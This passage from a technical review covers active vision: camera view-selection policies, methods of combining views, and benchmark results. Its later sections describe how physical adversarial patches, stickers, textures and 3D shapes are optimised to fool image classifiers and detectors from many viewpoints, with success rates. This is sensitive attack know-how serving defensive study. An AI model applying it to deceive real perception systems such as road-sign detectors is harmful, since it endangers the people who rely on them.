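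The planner stops when answering now has a lower expected penalty than moving, taking another view and continuing from there. At 99% confidence, the expected penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 points, which is less than the penalty for any further view. This rule probably explains why the planner needed only 2.1 views when the bottle was absent, while the greedy system needed 5.3. Part of the planner's advantage in total penalty therefore comes from stopping at a better time rather than choosing better views.

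Jayaraman and Grauman (2016), in *Look-ahead before you leap*, had one of the older methods in their comparison stop as soon as two consecutive views produced the same class. This is risky when the views are close together, because the classifier often makes the same error on neighbouring images. If the system instead stops when its confidence reaches a threshold, a patch that makes the classifier confidently wrong stops it after the first image. Requiring a minimum number of views would prevent this, but the system would then take extra views of every easy object.

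Stopping matters even more if the system answers from its last image alone, as Sakamoto and colleagues' system does. It sometimes reached a view that showed the answer, failed to stop, and ended at a worse one. The score rose from 3.05 to 3.16 when the researchers instead used the best view from each search. They chose that view using the original model's estimate of whether it could answer from it. The gain was larger than that from adding a second step of lookahead.

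### Policies learned from examples and rewards

A system can learn which movements work instead of calculating the gain of each one. *Pairwise Decomposition of Image Sequences for Active Multi-View Recognition* does this with labelled examples. The researchers paired each training image with every other image of the same object and ran the pairs through a classifier. The pair for which the classifier gave the correct class the highest probability showed which way the camera should have moved. A second network then learned to predict that movement from the first image alone. This is fast, but the network bases each movement on a single image and looks only one move ahead.

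In reinforcement learning, a program tries out movements, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat the movements that earned higher rewards. The reward can come at the end of a sequence of movements, so the program can learn to make a move that reveals nothing at first but leads to a good view later. *Next-Best-View Estimation based on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Object Classification* uses an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program proposes movements and another estimates how much reward will follow. Its training also includes an entropy term, which measures how varied the program's choice of movements is, not how uncertain its classification of the object is.

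Jayaraman and Grauman trained the whole loop as one neural network. At each step, a sensor module turns the new image and the movement that led to it into a list of numbers. A recurrent network called the aggregator merges this list into a memory, *a*, which carries information from one step to the next. An actor module uses the memory to give each permitted movement *m* a probability, π, and draws the next movement at random according to those probabilities. After a fixed number of steps, a classifier turns the memory into class probabilities. The memory serves as the belief, and the network has no table of likelihoods.

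The sensor, aggregator and classifier can learn by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight in a network affects its error. The actor's random draw interrupts that calculation, so Jayaraman and Grauman trained it with a method called REINFORCE, which changes the weights *W* in proportion to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\,\nabla_W \log \pi(m_t\mid a_{t-1})$$

The reward *R* depends on whether the final answer is correct, compared with always guessing the most common class. Every movement in the sequence becomes more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. Useless movements in a successful sequence therefore become more likely too, and the program needs many sequences to average this out.

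A fifth module, called lookahead, learns to predict the effect of the network's own motion. It takes the current memory and the chosen movement, and predicts what the memory will be after the next image. Training penalises the difference between the predicted memory *â* and the actual one:

$$d(\hat a_t,a_t)=1-\frac{\hat a_t\cdot a_t}{\lVert\hat a_t\rVert\,\lVert a_t\rVert}$$

The lookahead module predicts the memory rather than the image, so it does not have to generate an image of the far side of an unfamiliar mug. The penalty for wrong predictions also changes the sensor and the aggregator, which pushes the network towards a memory that changes predictably with movement. Jayaraman and Grauman use the module only in training. After training, the actor chooses each movement directly from the memory, without simulating the candidates. The network with lookahead was more accurate than a system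 that moved at random, and slightly more accurate than the same network without lookahead.

Researchers have since trained camera policies against adversarial patches as well. Li and colleagues warn that a learned policy may rely on details of its training environment, such as the lighting, the camera's calibration or the size of the permitted movements. They recommend testing policies on real equipment and in new environments, not just on new runs of the same simulator.

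### Combining the views

If a classifier returns probabilities for each of *K* views, a system can average them or multiply them:

$$p_{\text{avg}}(y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(y),\qquad p_{\text{prod}}(y)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(y)$$

After multiplying each class's scores across the views, the system rescales the results to add up to one. *Marginalised Stacked Denoising Autoencoders for Robust Representation of Real-Time Multi-View Action Recognition* notes that averaging assumes every view contributes equally, while multiplying assumes the views are independent. *Multi-view classification with convolutional neural networks* adds a third option, taking each class's highest score from any view.

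The table uses invented figures to compare averaging and multiplying when the object is a mug and the system must choose between mug and bowl.

| Probability of "mug" in each view | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three views at 0.5, one at 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Three views at 0.9, one at 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Ten nearly identical views at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Multiplying the probabilities from each view preserves the evidence from one clear view of the handle, while averaging dilutes it with three views that show nothing. But multiplying also lets one view that yields a wrong answer with high confidence, such as a close look at an adversarial patch, outweigh three good ones.

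Multiplying the probabilities from the ten nearly identical views creates false confidence. The classifier slightly favours "bowl" in each view, by 0.6 to 0.4, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Over ten views, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the system is 98% sure of the wrong answer even though it has learned almost nothing since the first image. When the classes are equally common, multiplying is the correct use of Bayes' rule only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and, for a given class, its errors in one view are unrelated to its errors in another. Neighbouring views share the same lighting, background and hidden handle, and often the same visible patch, so their errors are likely to be related.

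Velez and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to observations from nearby positions. In the simpler of their two methods, the weight α rises from zero at a position the robot has already used to one at a set distance, which they chose as three metres for doors:

$$b_{\text{new}}(y)=\left(\alpha\,\frac{P(o\mid y,s)}{P(o\mid s)}+1-\alpha\right)b(y)$$

If the robot in the mug example moves only a tenth of the set distance and the detector reports a handle, the robot's belief in "mug" rises from 50% to 54% instead of to 95%. The same weighting lowers the expected gain of nearby views, so the system tends to spread its views out.

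In simulations with two real signs and two false ones, 93% of the signs accepted by their second method, which learns the correlations from data, were real (precision), and it accepted 72% of the real signs (recall). A planner that treated observations as independent became overconfident, with a precision of 54% and a recall of 43%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the other planner was also limited to a coarse grid of positions. Each method also had only 20 runs. With one real sign, the two planners' scores were within the margin of error.

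Averaging also did better than multiplying in *A deep neural network model for multi-view human activity recognition*, which classified people's actions from several cameras. The arithmetic mean of the cameras' scores gave 97.22% accuracy and the geometric mean gave 93.93%. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so it always picks the same class as multiplying the scores. Combining the cameras' features before classification gave 95.71%.

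Features are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and they can hold details that the final probabilities leave out. Su, Maji and colleagues (2015) introduced MVCNN, a network that combines features from several views, in *Multi-view Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Shape Recognition*. It runs the same layers on every view, keeps the highest value of each feature across the views, and passes the result to the remaining layers for classification. If a handle shows strongly in only one view, the combined features still include it. They could also include the wrong features if a patch strongly activates them in one view.

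Su and colleagues tested MVCNN on computer models of objects from 40 categories, with up to 12 views from a fixed ring of cameras. A comparable network with a single view was 85.1% accurate. Adding up its scores over 12 views gave 88.6%, and MVCNN gave 89.9%. The extra views added 3.5 points and MVCNN's method of combining them added another 1.3, without any choice of viewpoint. Su and colleagues found that taking the highest value of each feature worked better than taking the mean, while in the activity study averaging the scores worked better than combining features.

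Keeping the highest value ignores the order of the views and how the camera moved between them. A recurrent memory like Jayaraman and Grauman's can use both, and with enough training data could in principle learn that a tiny movement brings little new evidence. When they compared it with averaging on random views, the recurrent memory did better on a dataset of 8,992 panoramic scenes but worse on a dataset of 816 videos of handheld toys. They suggest that on the smaller dataset the network could fit the training examples from single views, so training did little to teach it how to combine several.

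## How much does moving improve accuracy on ordinary objects?

A system that chooses its views well is usually more accurate than one that gathers the same number of views without choosing them. In the experiments below, the advantage ranges from less than 1 percentage point to more than 20. It is small when the classifier is accurate and the unchosen views cover the object well, and large when the classifier is weak and uses only the latest image.

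The classification experiments date from 2015 to 2017. Their networks are long out of date, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the accuracies.

### Turning round in a scene

Jayaraman and Grauman give the clearest breakdown of where the gain in accuracy comes from, although their larger test used scenes rather than objects. They cut each of 8,992 panoramas into overlapping views, 45° wide and 30° apart. The system started at a random view and had to classify the place as one of 26 kinds, such as a bedroom or living room. At each step it could turn to any view in a 5-by-7 block around the current one, and it made its classification after five views.

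| Views and how the system combined them | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One view | 40.1% |
| Five random views, averaged | 54.2% |
| Five random views, recurrent memory | 55.6% |
| Five views from the learned policy, recurrent memory | 65.3% |
| The same, with the lookahead module in training | 66.0% |

Four extra random views add 14.1 points, the recurrent memory adds 1.4 and the learned policy adds 9.7. The standard errors over five training runs were below 0.6 points, so the policy's gain is not due to chance, though the last 0.7 points might be. A little of the 9.7 points may come from better training data rather than the choice of views itself, because each network trained on the views its own movements produced, and the policy's views were probably better to learn from.

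In one example, the network misidentified the scene from its first view. The camera then turned to a crowd of people, then in the direction they were looking, and the network identified the scene correctly within two moves. Scenes suit this kind of test because almost every turn shows something new, whereas many views of a mug are nearly the same.

Choosing views did not help every system. Jayaraman and Grauman also ran three older methods that pick views or combine them by rules from information theory and Bayesian statistics. The best reached 48.2% accuracy with five views, six points below simply averaging random views. These methods train a separate classifier for each camera pose, so each classifier has fewer training examples, and choosing views well cannot make up for the weaker classifiers that result.

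### Toys in a robot's hand

For objects, Jayaraman and Grauman used GERMS, a dataset that Malmir, Sikka and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Q-learning for Active Recognition of GERMS*. It contains videos of 136 soft toys shaped like microbes and human cells. A humanoid robot held each toy in front of its camera and turned its wrist through 180° while recording. Researchers can replay the frames in any order to simulate other wrist movements. Turning the toy changes the viewpoint in the same way as moving the camera around it.

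With one view, Jayaraman and Grauman's network named 40.3% of the toys correctly. Averaging two random views gave 45.7% and averaging three gave 47.0%. One version of their learned policy scored 48.0% with two views. A second random view therefore added about five points, and choosing that view added about two more, a much smaller gain from choice than in the panoramas. A policy has little to gain when the available views are similar, and Jayaraman and Grauman point out that different views of a toy look more alike than different views of a room. They also note that the toy dataset is small and that the wrist turns about only one axis.

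Malmir and colleagues had trained their own policy on the toys. The policy chose among ten wrist rotations, from about 3° to 45° in either direction, and they compared it with choosing rotations at random and with always turning to the next position. They report that it reached high accuracy after short inspections. However, the group's follow-up, *Deep Active Object Recognition by Joint Label and Action Prediction*, identifies a flaw in how that system combined views. The system multiplied the probabilities from each view, so a policy could raise its accuracy by returning to a view that the classifier handled well, without collecting new evidence. The group replaced the multiplication with a learned model of the probabilities that each toy and movement tend to produce, and reported better results.

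### Moving through real rooms

Ammirato, Poirson and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset for Developing and Benchmarking Active Vision*, tested a policy on photographs of real rooms. Their robot photographed nine scenes in homes and office buildings, taking a picture every 30° at points 30 cm apart. The dataset has more than 20,000 images, and a program can simulate a robot's path by switching from one image to a neighbouring one.

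The task was to name a particular product, such as a bottle of hot sauce, inside a box drawn on the image. At each step the system could move forward, back, left or right, or rotate either way. Ammirato and colleagues rewarded the policy that chose these moves with the classifier's score whenever the answer was right. They decided against training it to avoid views where something blocked the object, because a classifier can sometimes recognise a mostly hidden object from one small distinctive part.

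The table averages the accuracies over their three divisions of the data into training and test sets.

| How the camera moved | Start | 3 moves | 5 moves | 10 moves | 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 32% | 46% | 51% | 56% | 59% |
| Random moves | 32% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 37% |
| Always forward | 32% | 32% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

After 20 moves, the policy is 22 points more accurate than random movement. Moving forward hardly improved accuracy, even though many of the objects were small and far away. This may have been because the camera wasn't facing the object or soon ran out of room.

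The classifier answered from the current image alone and discarded the earlier ones, so the experiment measured whether the camera ended up in a better place, not whether extra views are useful. Random movement gave flat results because a random path usually ends somewhere no better than where it began. If the system had combined the images along the way, random movement would probably have done much better, as it did in the panoramas. Ammirato and colleagues list combining the views as a possible improvement.

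The starting accuracy also left a lot of room for improvement. Ammirato and colleagues trained the classifier on studio photographs of the products pasted onto random backgrounds, but tested it in cluttered rooms. A stronger classifier would get more of the first views right, leaving the policy fewer errors to correct.

### A strong classifier and a fair control

*Pairwise Decomposition of Image Sequences for Active Multi-View Recognition* measured how much choosing the viewpoint improves accuracy, using a much more accurate classifier. The objects were computer models from 40 categories, rendered as greyscale images and depth maps from viewpoints 30° apart over a whole sphere around each object. The same classifier processed every sequence, so the rows of the table differ only in how the camera moved.

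| How the camera moved | 3 views | 6 views | 12 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps to neighbouring viewpoints | 86.1% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| Straight path in a random direction | 86.7% | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Path planned from predicted classification confidence | 87.4% | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Jump to the best predicted view anywhere | 88.5% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

Going from 3 to 12 random views raises accuracy by 4.0 points. With the same number of views, planning the path adds 1.3 to 1.7 points over random steps. About half of that gain comes from not revisiting earlier views. A straight path also avoids repeats, with no choice beyond its direction, and planning beats it by only 0.7 to 0.8 points. On a smaller set of 10 categories, with six views, the straight path gained 3.4 of the 4.1 points that separated planning from random steps.

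A camera on a fixed ring, 30° above the ground plane, did nearly as well as the planned path, with accuracies of 87.0%, 89.5% and 91.1%. It had an easier start, because the planned path could begin anywhere on the sphere, including underneath the object. But if engineers know which way up the objects will be, they can get most of the benefit by putting the ring at a sensible height.

With many views, the way the classifier combined them mattered more than planning. On that ring, with grey images only, a similar network that classified each view separately and took a vote scored 88.1% with 12 views. The paper's method, which classifies pairs of views and gives more weight to informative pairs, scored 90.7%. With only three views, the difference fell from 2.6 points to 0.5.

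Free jumps did best, and six of them beat a straight path of 12 views. But a real camera has to travel to the next viewpoint and could take pictures on the way, so the researchers consider the planned path more practical. They assumed that the system knows the camera's exact position relative to the object, and they rendered each object alone, with nothing in front of it.

### Vision-language models in 2026

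Two studies from 2026 test how well current vision-language models steer a camera to answer questions. *E3VS-Bench* (Sakamoto, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses 99 indoor scenes from a public collection reconstructed by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can render a realistic image of it from any position. A typical question asks about the text on a package or whether a door is open. The model can take up to 25 steps, each moving the camera 25 cm or turning it 30°.

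GPT-5.1 then answers the question from the last image, whichever model steered the camera, and grades the answer from 1 to 5. People who steer the camera answer for themselves. The table gives the mean scores on the 377 test cases.

| How the final view was chosen | Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | GPT-5.1 | 2.28 |
| Steered by GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 2.42 |
| Steered by Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-5.1 | 2.79 |
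| Steered by a person | Person | 3.53 |
| Picked in advance by annotators | GPT-5.1 | 3.60 |
| Picked in advance by annotators | Person | 4.12 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, gained 0.51 over random moves. A view that annotators picked for its evidence gained 1.32, so the best model achieved about 40% of the possible improvement from choosing well. Two models did slightly worse than random moves.

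The benchmark does not isolate the gain from moving at all. The researchers removed every question that GPT-5.1 could answer from the starting view, so its score there would be low by construction. They tested the starting views with other models instead, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.14. The small difference between 2.14 and 2.28 could come from the change of model.

Sakamoto and colleagues also gave two of the steering models the last three or five images instead of only the current one. The models took fewer steps and hit fewer obstacles, but the scores did not improve significantly. This test could not show whether combining views helps a vision-language model answer questions, because the extra images went only to the model that chose the moves, and the answer still came from the final image alone. Annotators had also rejected any question that needed more than one view to answer.

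In the researchers' own data, people who saw one well-placed image scored 3.82 on counting questions, so a single view was usually enough. This casts doubt on the researchers' explanation that the models scored poorly on these questions because answering them requires accumulating evidence along the path.

The rendering-free lookahead study by Sakamoto and colleagues, which used the same 377 cases, qualifies the finding about extra images by showing that a steering model did benefit from its history when trained. On the validation cases, the model scored 2.75 from the current image alone, 2.96 with a list of its last three moves, and 3.10 with recent images. More than half of the gain came from knowing which moves it had just made. In *I-Perceive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly report that a model that predicts a camera position from a written instruction made better predictions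 when it received more images of the surroundings.

Training raised the lookahead model's score from 2.14 to 3.05. This gain comes entirely from where the camera ended up, because the answering model and the final-image rule were the same with and without training. However, not all of the gain reflects finding informative views. Before training, 78% of the model's moves repeated the move it had made two steps earlier, a sign that it was often stuck going back and forth. The study has no random baseline, so it does not show how much of the gain a policy could get just by breaking out of that loop. Copying the moves of the teaching program, which could render future views, raised the score to only 2.47.

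Small differences between models on this benchmark are not reliable. *E3VS-Bench* ranks Gemini 3.0 Flash above GPT-5.1, by 2.79 to 2.42. The lookahead study, which used a newer model as grader, ranks GPT-5.1 higher, by 2.81 to 2.62. The correlation between the grades in *E3VS-Bench* and human grades was also only 0.54. The trained model's lead over the same model without training is much larger than these discrepancies.

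The trained model also did better than the untrained one on a real robot arm, where Sakamoto and colleagues ran 90 trials with three questions. It averaged 3.80 on a question about a pot and 3.00 on one about an oven, while the untrained model averaged 1.40 on each. On the third question, which required reading the text on a blue package, the trained model scored 2.20 and GPT-5.1 scored 2.60.

For classification, the two studies are useful mainly as evidence about choosing views. A model that can find the label on a sack can probably also find the handle of a mug. But the size of the gain does not carry over, because the benchmark keeps only inadequate starting views. An ordinary classifier is often right from its first frame, so the benchmark makes moving look more valuable than it would be in everyday use. On the other hand, answering from one image leaves out any gain from combining several,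 which could understate the benefit of moving.

### When another view adds little or does harm

Each further view tends to add less than the one before, and the gains shrink sooner when the views are well chosen. With free jumps in the pairwise study, going from three views to six added 3.0 points, while going from six to 12 added only 0.5. With random steps, the gains were 2.3 and 1.7 points. A good policy collects the informative views early, and random movement partly catches up later. Choosing is therefore most useful when the system can take only a few views.

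Ammirato and colleagues' policy gained 14 points in its first three moves and about three in its last ten. Their system kept no earlier evidence, so the cause there must be different. Once the camera reaches a position from which the classifier does well, moving again adds little.

Some errors remain however many views the system takes. GERMS includes three brain-cell toys that look identical from behind, and three cancer-cell toys with the same problem. Their fronts differ, but the robot's wrist turns through only half a circle about one axis, so the camera may never see the front of a toy handed over at an awkward angle. In the pairwise study's grey renders, a pencil holder and a tumbler with the same shape would look identical from all 12 viewpoints, and only colour, texture or context could separate them. A policy that keeps searching for a decisive view of such an object uses all its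 allowed views without resolving the ambiguity.

A later view can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In Ammirato and colleagues' rooms, three random moves lowered average accuracy from 32% to 29%, so at least 3% of the test cases went from right to wrong. The true share is probably higher, because cases that went from wrong to right offset some of the loss.

*E3VS-Bench* started two models at views that already showed the answer. GPT-5.1 would have scored 3.60 from those images if the models had stopped at once. Both kept moving instead. Qwen3-VL-8B took 12 steps on average and ended with 3.38, while Gemini 3.0 Flash took 6.6 and ended with 3.41. The trained model in the lookahead study also moved on from a view where the text on a plastic sack was readable.

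Combining the views makes it less likely that moving will turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but it can still happen. Suppose a classifier gives "mug" a probability of 0.7 in the first view and 0.2 in the second, with "bowl" as the only alternative. The average for "mug" is 0.45, so the system changes its correct answer to "bowl".

Jayaraman and Grauman also tested a variant that averaged the network's answers from every step instead of using only the last one. This helped on the toys but lowered accuracy on the panoramas from 66.0% to 62.6%, because the early answers were based on less evidence and the final one already took all five views into account.

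## Do adversarial objects still fool a classifier when the camera moves?

Moving the camera defeats many attacks designed for a single image, but it often fails against attacks designed to work from many viewpoints. Researchers debated this in 2017 and 2018, mostly using stop signs as the example. A car driving towards a sign photographs it from changing distances and angles without planning the views.

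### The case that movement is enough

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical adversarial examples work only from a small range of viewpoints. They tested this on YOLO, a detector. A detector draws a box round each object it finds in an image and names it, whereas a classifier gives one name to the whole image.

They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign, and altered each crop to fool YOLO. They used three standard methods, all of which calculate the alteration for one fixed image. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

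| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search for a small change | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attack methods roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones, but this is a weak test of the attacks because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance.

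Moving further away did not always weaken the attack. Lu and colleagues also altered 30 signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, then tested YOLO on the prints. With the one-step method, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% of the unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, it detected only 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the unaltered signs. These patterns were coarser, so they probably showed up better from further away. A pattern may work best at one range of distances, and a moving camera can enter that range as well as leave it.

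Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running. In one case YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball for two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could ignore the occasional error by taking a rolling majority vote over its frames. But none of their attacks were designed to account for camera movement, and they left open whether anyone could make an object that fooled a network from most viewpoints.

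### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made such objects. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises the average loss over camera positions, as in the patch-maker's formula, but with a limit on visible change:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim T}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(R(x',s)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim T}\,d\big(R(x',s),R(x,s)\big)<\epsilon$$

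Here *x* is the object's original texture (the colours on its surface) and *x*′ is the altered one. *R*(*x*′, *s*) is the image of the object from camera position *s*, and *T* is the range of positions the attacker expects. The second part limits how much the object's appearance may differ from the original on average. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer maximises the log probability of that class instead of the loss.

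At each step, the program renders the object in 40 random poses. It calculates how a small change to each point of the texture would affect the average over those poses, and adjusts the texture accordingly. The calculation is manageable because, for a given pose, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with ten 3D models and 20 random target classes for each. They attacked Inception-v3, which Alcorn and colleagues also tested on odd poses. The classifier identified the unaltered models correctly in 68.8% of poses. Averaged over the 200 altered objects, it chose the target class in 83.4% of poses and the correct class in 1.1%.

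They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball. Colour printing is inaccurate, so they also averaged over random colour errors, along with changes in lighting and camera noise. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking round it and moving the camera up and down.

| Printed object | Chosen wrong class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to be classified as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
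| Baseball, to be classified as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the attack's target label, such as "revolver" for the turtle.

Two objects are enough to show that such attacks exist, but too few to show how often an attacker would succeed. The experiment is also a better answer to Lu and colleagues on angle than on distance. The simulated objects could turn to any angle, but the camera's distance varied by only 20% from nearest to furthest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled it.

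Athalye and colleagues conclude that randomly transforming the input is not a secure defence, because the attacker can average over the transformations. The same argument applies to random camera movement, except that a camera moving round an object can see a side the attacker has not altered, whereas resizing or rotating a stored image never removes the adversarial pattern.

### Stop signs again

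Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, covered a much wider range of distances. They also averaged over views, but used real photographs of a sign from different positions as well as artificial changes. They confined the pattern to part of the sign so it would look like graffiti, and added a term to the objective that penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce.

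A classifier trained on American road signs read a stop sign with black and white stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign in photographs from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to one side. When it classified every tenth frame of a video filmed from a car driving towards the sign, it made the same error in 84.8% of those frames. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, gave the answer the attacker intended from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames from the car.

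They also put a sticker on a coffee mug and photographed it 14 times, from 8 to 32 inches away. Inception-v3 classified it as a cash machine in ten photos and a pitcher in four, so no vote over those images could have been right. But the camera was always straight in front of the mug or 15° to the side, so the test does not show how the model would classify the mug from the back.

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and slant. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that a detector's boxes are never exact, so the pattern keeps shifting within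 the box and may stop working.

The objection is fair, but the test changed both the network and the cropping. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for two small classifiers, not for YOLO or Faster R-CNN. When they later cropped the images semi-randomly, the classifiers still misclassified 90% and 100% of them, although they gave the attacker's chosen answer less often (70% and 60%). Loose cropping alone therefore does not explain why the detectors found the signs.

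By the end of the year, three of the same sceptics had built a working attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) designed patterns to lower the detector's average score over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. When they pasted the patterns into 260 video frames, Faster R-CNN found the sign in only 12. Two of the three patterns had little effect when printed on real signs. The third, by far the most visible, cut detection to 37%, compared with 74% for a smaller unaltered sign nearby.

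Lu, Sibai and Fabry also tried two simple ways of smoothing the image before detection. Both restored detection of all ten signs they had altered for a single image, but did almost nothing against patterns designed for many views. A pattern must be large and coarse to survive changes of viewpoint, so smoothing does not remove it. Its size and coarseness also make it easier for a person to notice.

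In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then extended their method to detectors by also averaging over the sign's size and position in the image. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames when a printed poster covered it and in 63.5% when it had only stickers. The same poster fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of outdoor frames, although they had not designed it for that detector.

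These results show that a physical object can fool a detector from a moving camera, though success varies widely with the network and the setting. They are weaker evidence of how likely anyone is to attack a stop sign this way. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes less effort. No choice of viewpoint would make a sign under a bag readable.

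### Why a wider range of views is harder to attack

The attacker must use the same texture for every view. A point on the surface appears larger in one image, more slanted in another and next to different pixels in a third, so a colour that increases the loss in one view may reduce it in another. These effects partly cancel when the program averages the loss over the views. Under the same limit on visible change, a texture optimised for a wide range of views cannot do better on a narrow part of that range than the best texture for that part alone.

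The attacker can compensate for camera movement by making a more visible change. Athalye and colleagues found that an image generally has to be altered more to keep fooling a classifier across a wider range of transformations. For example, making an adversarial image robust to rotations of up to 30° takes less change than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

Views from opposite sides of an object conflict less, because they show different parts of the surface. An attacker who can recolour a whole turtle can optimise its left and right sides almost separately, but a single sticker does not affect the views from behind. A wide range of views therefore hinders attackers more when they can alter less of the object.

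Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, measured the effect of the range by attacking an object's shape. They slightly moved points on the surface of 3D models of objects such as aeroplanes and bottles, which had no surface pattern. People still chose the correct one of two names in 99% of trials. With the camera fixed, the classifier gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen almost every time.

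They then optimised the shape for 5, 10 or 15 viewpoints spread over part of a circle round the object, and tested it from 20 other viewpoints in the same range. The table shows the share of new views in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Viewpoints used to design the attack | 15° range | 35° range | 60° range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
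| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

The attack succeeds less often as the range widens, partly because each row spreads the same number of viewpoints more thinly. Along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the spacing stays roughly constant at one viewpoint every 3° or 4°, but success still drops from 67% to 48%. The attacker can recover some of the loss by using more viewpoints. Over the 35° range, going from 5 to 15 viewpoints raised success from 45% to 74%.

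In the remaining views, the classifier may have given a different wrong answer. The figures also come from computer renderings. When Xiao and colleagues rendered the altered shapes with a more realistic renderer, the same classifiers were still wrong about 60% of the time, but they seldom gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks are designed for a range of viewpoints. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) optimises a camouflage pattern over the surface of a 3D object, repeatedly hiding parts of the pattern so that it cannot rely on one region and leave the sides bare. The researchers report that the camouflage works from all round the object and against several models. *R-PGA* (2026) creates physical camouflage using a 3D reconstruction with adjustable lighting, so an attacker can prepare for changes in lighting as well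 as viewpoint.

An attacker may not need to touch the target. *SABER* (2025) uses a separate object to stop a vehicle's detector from recognising other vehicles nearby. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) uses a textured 3D object against robots that turn camera images directly into arm movements. A solid object's appearance changes less than a flat patch's at steep angles, which suits attacks on moving cameras.

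*VIPA* (2026) is closer to the mug problem because it attacks image classifiers. It uses a projector to shine an adversarial pattern onto the object, and tests the pattern from 20 viewpoints that were not used to design it. All 20 are within the 180° in front of the scene, because the projector lights only one side. A camera that moved behind the object would not see the pattern.

*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital attack on the kind of scene reconstruction that *E3VS-Bench* uses, in which the colour of each blob can depend on the viewing angle. The attack hides adversarial textures that appear only from chosen viewpoints, so a car can look normal from one position and fool a detector from another. Moving the camera can therefore cause an error. The attacker has to be able to edit the reconstruction, so the attack threatens simulators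 more than cameras in the real world.

The other attack, in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), adds a coordinated set of perturbations to several images of a scene after capture. It targets a model that reconstructs scenes in 3D, not a classifier. But the paper reports that the attack works in real time, which makes it less safe to assume that a moving camera changes views too quickly for an attacker with access to its data link to keep up.

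### What a vote over several views can do

Lu and colleagues' rolling vote is the simplest way to combine views. Suppose a system takes five views, each view is wrong with probability *q*, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three views are wrong:

$$P(\text{majority wrong})=10q^3(1-q)^2+5q^4(1-q)+q^5$$

If *q* is 0.3, this gives 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or about 16%, so voting nearly halves the error rate. If *q* is 0.9, it gives 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590, or about 99%, which is worse than the 90% error rate of a single view.

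The table applies the formula to some of the measured attacks, as if their views were independent.

| Attack | One view wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poster on a stop sign, Faster R-CNN outdoors | 40.2% | 32% |
| Stickers on a stop sign, YOLO v2 outdoors | 63.5% | 74% |
| 3D-printed baseball, Inception-v3 | 90% | 99% |

Voting reduces errors if an attack succeeds in fewer than half of the views, and increases them if it succeeds in more than half. Adding views strengthens both effects. With 15 views instead of five, the 16% error rate falls to 5%, while the 99% rate rises closer to 100%.

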